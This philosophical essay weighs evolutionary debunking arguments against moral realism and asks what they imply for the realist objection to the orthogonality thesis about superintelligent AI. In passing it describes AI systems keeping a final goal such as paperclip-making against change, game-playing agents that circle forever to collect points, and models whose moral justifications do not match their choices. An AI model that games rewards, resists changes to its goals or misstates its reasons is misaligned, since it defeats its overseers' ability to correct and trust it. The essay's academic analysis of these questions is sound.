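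Suppose two moral codes answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 60 of them. Contradiction alone shows that exactly one code is wrong on each of those 60, so the codes average at least 30 errors. That is substantial, but no worse than guessing, which would produce about 50. The average would be 70 if both codes were also wrong wherever they agree, but we can't determine by logic whether they are. Adding more codes would never guarantee an average above 50, because the more common answer to each question might be the right one. The guaranteed minimum can exceed 50 only when questions have more than two possible answers, as with the 45 presidents.

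Contradiction alone therefore doesn't show that most of our moral beliefs are false, but the debunker may not need to show that. If evolution was equally likely to give us either code, then on each of the 60 disputed questions it had an even chance of giving us the right answer, whichever answer that is. If you learn that you formed a belief by tossing a coin, you should give it up, even though the coin was as likely to be right as wrong. So if the chances were even, we could have reason to doubt many of our moral beliefs without first establishing Gap, which Vavova says is impossible.

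Evolution does have to have been about equally likely to give us either code, though. If it was nine times as likely to give us the one we have, then its chance of getting a disputed question right was either 90% or 10%, depending on which code is correct, and we can't tell which without moral assumptions. Koon argues that evolution could easily have gone differently, but nobody knows the odds, and the behavior of apes is very different from the moral beliefs of people.

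The codes also might not contradict each other. Moral realists can hold that what is right for a creature depends partly on its needs and nature. It might then be right for peaceful people descended from something like bonobos to live one way, and for people descended from something like chimpanzees to live another. Koon thinks most people would deny that Stalinism would be right for us if we had evolved to be natural Stalinists. That is surely true, but their reasons would probably be moral ones, which the debunker is not entitled to use.

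### What evolution did not leave to chance

Koon concedes that a few of our moral instincts, such as our tendency to see our own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children, were probably not a matter of chance. Natural selection would have favored them in almost any conditions. Ape species differ widely in how they treat unrelated members of their own species, but they all avoid pain and care for their young.

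A belief is no more likely to be true because evolution was bound to give it to us, just as a wheel that always stops at the same number is no better a guide to American history than a fair one. So the concession does not by itself support realism, even though these instincts are close to the beliefs that third-factor accounts start from. Koon's second charge also applies to these instincts. Our moral instincts have what Koon calls a deviant origin, because evolution selected them mainly to make our ancestors cooperate, not to lead them to independent moral truths. Koon holds that this is evidence of unreliability unless we can confirm our moral beliefs by some other means.

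Guzmán (2026), in a dissertation on Street and Joyce, argues that neither adequately supports the inference from the origin of our moral beliefs to the conclusion that they are unjustified. Koon tries to support it with cases like Marcus's microchip, but Vavova's objection seems strongest here. A process that selects for something other than truth can still be reliable if what it selects for goes along with truth, as our beliefs about cliffs show. Knowing that it was useful to believe pain is bad therefore doesn't settle whether evolution misled us. The debunker would also need some reason to think that pain isn't bad, or at least that our thinking it bad has little to do with whether it is.

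On Vavova's view, realists may keep these beliefs, since nobody has shown that they are likely to be mistaken. Koon would say that their deviant origin is already enough reason to give them up. Even if Vavova is right, these beliefs give realists only a limited starting point. Realists who start from the badness of their own pain still have to explain why a stranger's pain matters. Koon's comparison with other apes also gives the most reason to suspect that chance shaped our beliefs when those beliefs concern how we treat strangers.

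## What this means for the moral-realist objection to the orthogonality thesis

Some moral realists expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover the moral truths and act on them. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which underlies many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to make paperclips.

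The realist objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would move the agent to act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would not keep just any final goal.

A forum essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a version of this argument. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and if realism is right, these should include moral beliefs. Believing something is wrong gives an agent a strong motive not to do it, so a superintelligent agent would probably be moral.

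"Probably" makes this weaker than the essay's title suggests, because Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that, for some goal, a human society determined to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail even with a million years and vast resources. The essay concedes that a superintelligent paperclip maker may be possible. It attacks Armstrong's separate claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little, which matters more for predicting what AI will do. *Against Coercion* (2026) is similarly cautious, giving humans and AI only a "decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones.

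One can also reject the orthogonality thesis without being a moral realist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that an agent's intelligence is completely separate from its values, and this criticism does not require any moral truths.

Vavova does not discuss AI in any of her three papers, so any conclusion about the realist objection is an inference from her arguments, not her own view.

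### Moral truths and the human precedent

Street uses evolutionary debunking to argue that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes. If she is right, the objection's first premise is false. Other debunkers conclude only that we have no moral knowledge, which leaves open that a machine might have some. But their conclusion would still weaken the objection by removing a precedent that realists can cite. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet we used our general intelligence to work out that slavery is wrong. If we have no moral knowledge, we are not an example of intelligence discovering moral truth.

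If Vavova's dilemma works, both attacks fail, but realism gains no support. Someone who thought realism was 30% likely, lost confidence after reading Street, and was then persuaded by Vavova should go back to about 30%. They would still need some other reason to think that there are moral truths, or that people have discovered any.

The debate also affects whether we should welcome a machine that discovers moral truth. Street thinks that if realism is true, most of our moral beliefs are probably false. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* observes that if our moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look nearly arbitrary to us. *Against Coercion* accepts that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. If most of our moral beliefs were false, we should therefore expect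 such an AI to do things that appall us. Vavova's dilemma removes this reason to expect appalling behavior, but it doesn't rule that behavior out.

### Whether intelligence leads to moral truth

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral truths. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning, and a machine could be too, even if it lacked whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths.

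Critics find it implausible that a mind superior to ours would have this gap. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reports an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that humans can ask whether their goals make sense, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. In a short summary of the paper, Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong gives examples of scientists who did, including the physicist Philipp Lenard. Even a strong link between intelligence and morality in people would be weak evidence about machines, because people of all levels of intelligence share much the same evolved moral outlook, and a machine might not share it.

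Natural selection did not directly produce any machine's beliefs, so Street's argument does not apply to them unchanged. But today's language models learn from human writing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies suggesting that models learn moral distinctions from text without explicit moral training, and that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. If evolution shaped the values in the text, it has indirectly shaped the models too.

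A debunker could also leave evolution out and start from the model's training. A model that has to predict what people write will do well if it learns what they think is right, whether or not they are correct. The same is true of what people write about physics, but beliefs about physics can also be tested against reality. Similarly, if a model has false beliefs about how a program works, its code will fail and training can correct them. There is no comparable test to expose a false moral belief that the model shares with its trainers.

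Vavova's dilemma also seems to apply to a debunker who argues that training has misled a model about morality, since the model could correct itself using whatever moral assumptions the debunker relied on to show this. A model trained on human writing would therefore have roughly our moral starting points and similar prospects of improving on them. If evolution led us indirectly to the truth that pain is bad, the model has learned that truth from us, so its agreement with us is not independent evidence that we are right.

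Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest that AIs might raise debunking arguments against their own values. An AI would know that humans had helped to select those values, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. It might come to distrust its values, as someone might come to distrust a strict religious upbringing. If Vavova is right, the AI would need some moral assumptions to conclude that its developers had misled it. For example, it would already have to think that there is more to morality than pleasing customers before it could object that they had trained it to please customers.

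But an AI might not reason as Vavova recommends. Dale and Saad point out that AIs could change their values in response to a debunking argument whether or not the argument is correct. They think it safer for an AI to change its values too little in response than too much. The realist hopes that an AI could reason its way out of a bad goal, but such an AI might also abandon a good one.

### Starting from nowhere

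Suppose instead that a machine learns physics and psychology but has no moral beliefs. It can predict exactly how much pain an act will cause. To conclude that the pain counts against the act, it needs a further premise, and it is hard to see how physics or psychology could supply one. It could pick moral premises at random and make them consistent, but they could still be false.

When Vavova writes that "we cannot get anywhere if we start from nowhere", her point is about evidence of error, not about how anyone first comes to know a moral truth. So the remark can't be used against the realist to show that a mind with no moral beliefs could never acquire a true one. If you know nothing about what is in two sealed boxes, you can't say whether their contents match, but you might still be able to open them and find out.

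Realists have several suggestions about how a machine might discover moral truths. One is that we grasp basic moral truths by reason, as we grasp mathematical ones, and a superintelligence would certainly be good at mathematics. However, mathematical mistakes often lead to contradictions, while a thoroughly immoral outlook can be consistent. Another suggestion relies on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view that some moral claims are conceptual truths. If "pain is bad" is one of them, any machine that had mastered the concepts could work it out. A third suggestion is that we know pain is bad because we have felt it, in which case a machine that could not feel pain might have to rely on our testimony.

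Vavova's account of evidence suggests a different problem for the realist if a machine starts with the wrong moral beliefs. Vavova requires evidence of error to be good by your own lights, which protects our belief that pain is bad. But the same requirement would protect a machine's belief that only paperclips are good, if the rest of its moral outlook gave it no reason for doubt. Telling the machine that we disagree might not help, since it would share almost no moral beliefs with us.

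A realist could answer that a superintelligence would simply see that paperclips don't matter. The realist may be right, but this answer requires a capacity for moral insight that Vavova's defense of our moral beliefs neither assumes nor supports. If her defense does explain why we may keep our moral starting points, it becomes harder to explain why a machine would have to give up very different ones.

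### From moral knowledge to action

Even if a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it might not care about them. The moral-realist objection assumes that moral knowledge would move a machine to act, and Dung thinks the objection fails at this premise. Vavova's arguments have no bearing on the premise, because they are about what we can rationally believe.

Dung allows that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it normally has no reason, given that goal, to adopt a moral one, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. In the summary, Dung compares this to wanting your own football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other team, so your present goal gives you a reason not to change it.

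People sometimes change their final goals. Dung replies that a machine's final goal may be more like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't reason ourselves out of. Dale and Saad mention an example that fits this reply less well, addicts who seek help to get rid of a desire. But addicts usually have other desires that the addiction frustrates, and a machine that cared only about paperclips would have no such desires.

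This reply assumes that moral knowledge can move an agent only by serving a goal it already has. Motivational internalists deny this, because they hold that judging something right or wrong necessarily motivates the person who judges it. Dung attributes to Olle Häggström the argument that if there are moral truths we can know and internalism is true, a superintelligence must be moral, because it would know what it ought to do and this knowledge would motivate it.

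Many philosophers accept at least part of the moral-realist objection. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. The survey does not show how many accepted both, and Dung thinks being a realist makes someone more likely to reject internalism.

Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Its moral motivation might also be too weak to outweigh its desire for paperclips. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concedes something similar in a note, defending the view that moral beliefs give sufficiently rational agents some motivation, which other motives could outweigh.

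Dung therefore grants the strongest form of internalism, on which moral judgment always motivates, and argues that it still does not help. The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well and can give others excellent advice, but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a sincere moral judgment, perhaps because the amoralist means only that other people call it wrong. They would say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so strong internalism does not rule out such a superintelligence.

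This reply shows that the realist objection is ambiguous about what it means to know the moral truths. If it only means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence may well know them, but strong internalism does not imply that it will act on them. If it requires sincere judgments that motivate, a superintelligence that knows the moral truths will have some motivation to act on them, but we can no longer assume that intelligence is enough for moral knowledge. The objection needs a single sense of "know" in which intelligence leads to moral knowledge and moral knowledge leads to motivation.

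Realists could claim that anyone who fully understood why agony is bad would start to care about preventing it. This would be a claim about how minds work, not about what counts as a moral judgment, so Dung's point about amoralists would not refute it. But internalism would not support it either, and it would need its own evidence.

Present language models offer little evidence about whether moral knowledge motivates. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much less mature reasoning. It proposes that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing as people do. If so, these models are not clear cases of moral knowledge failing to motivate, because they may not have the knowledge. But they show that a machine can talk well about morality without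 choosing accordingly.

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles forever because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, intelligence would limit a machine's goals, but those goals would not have to be moral.
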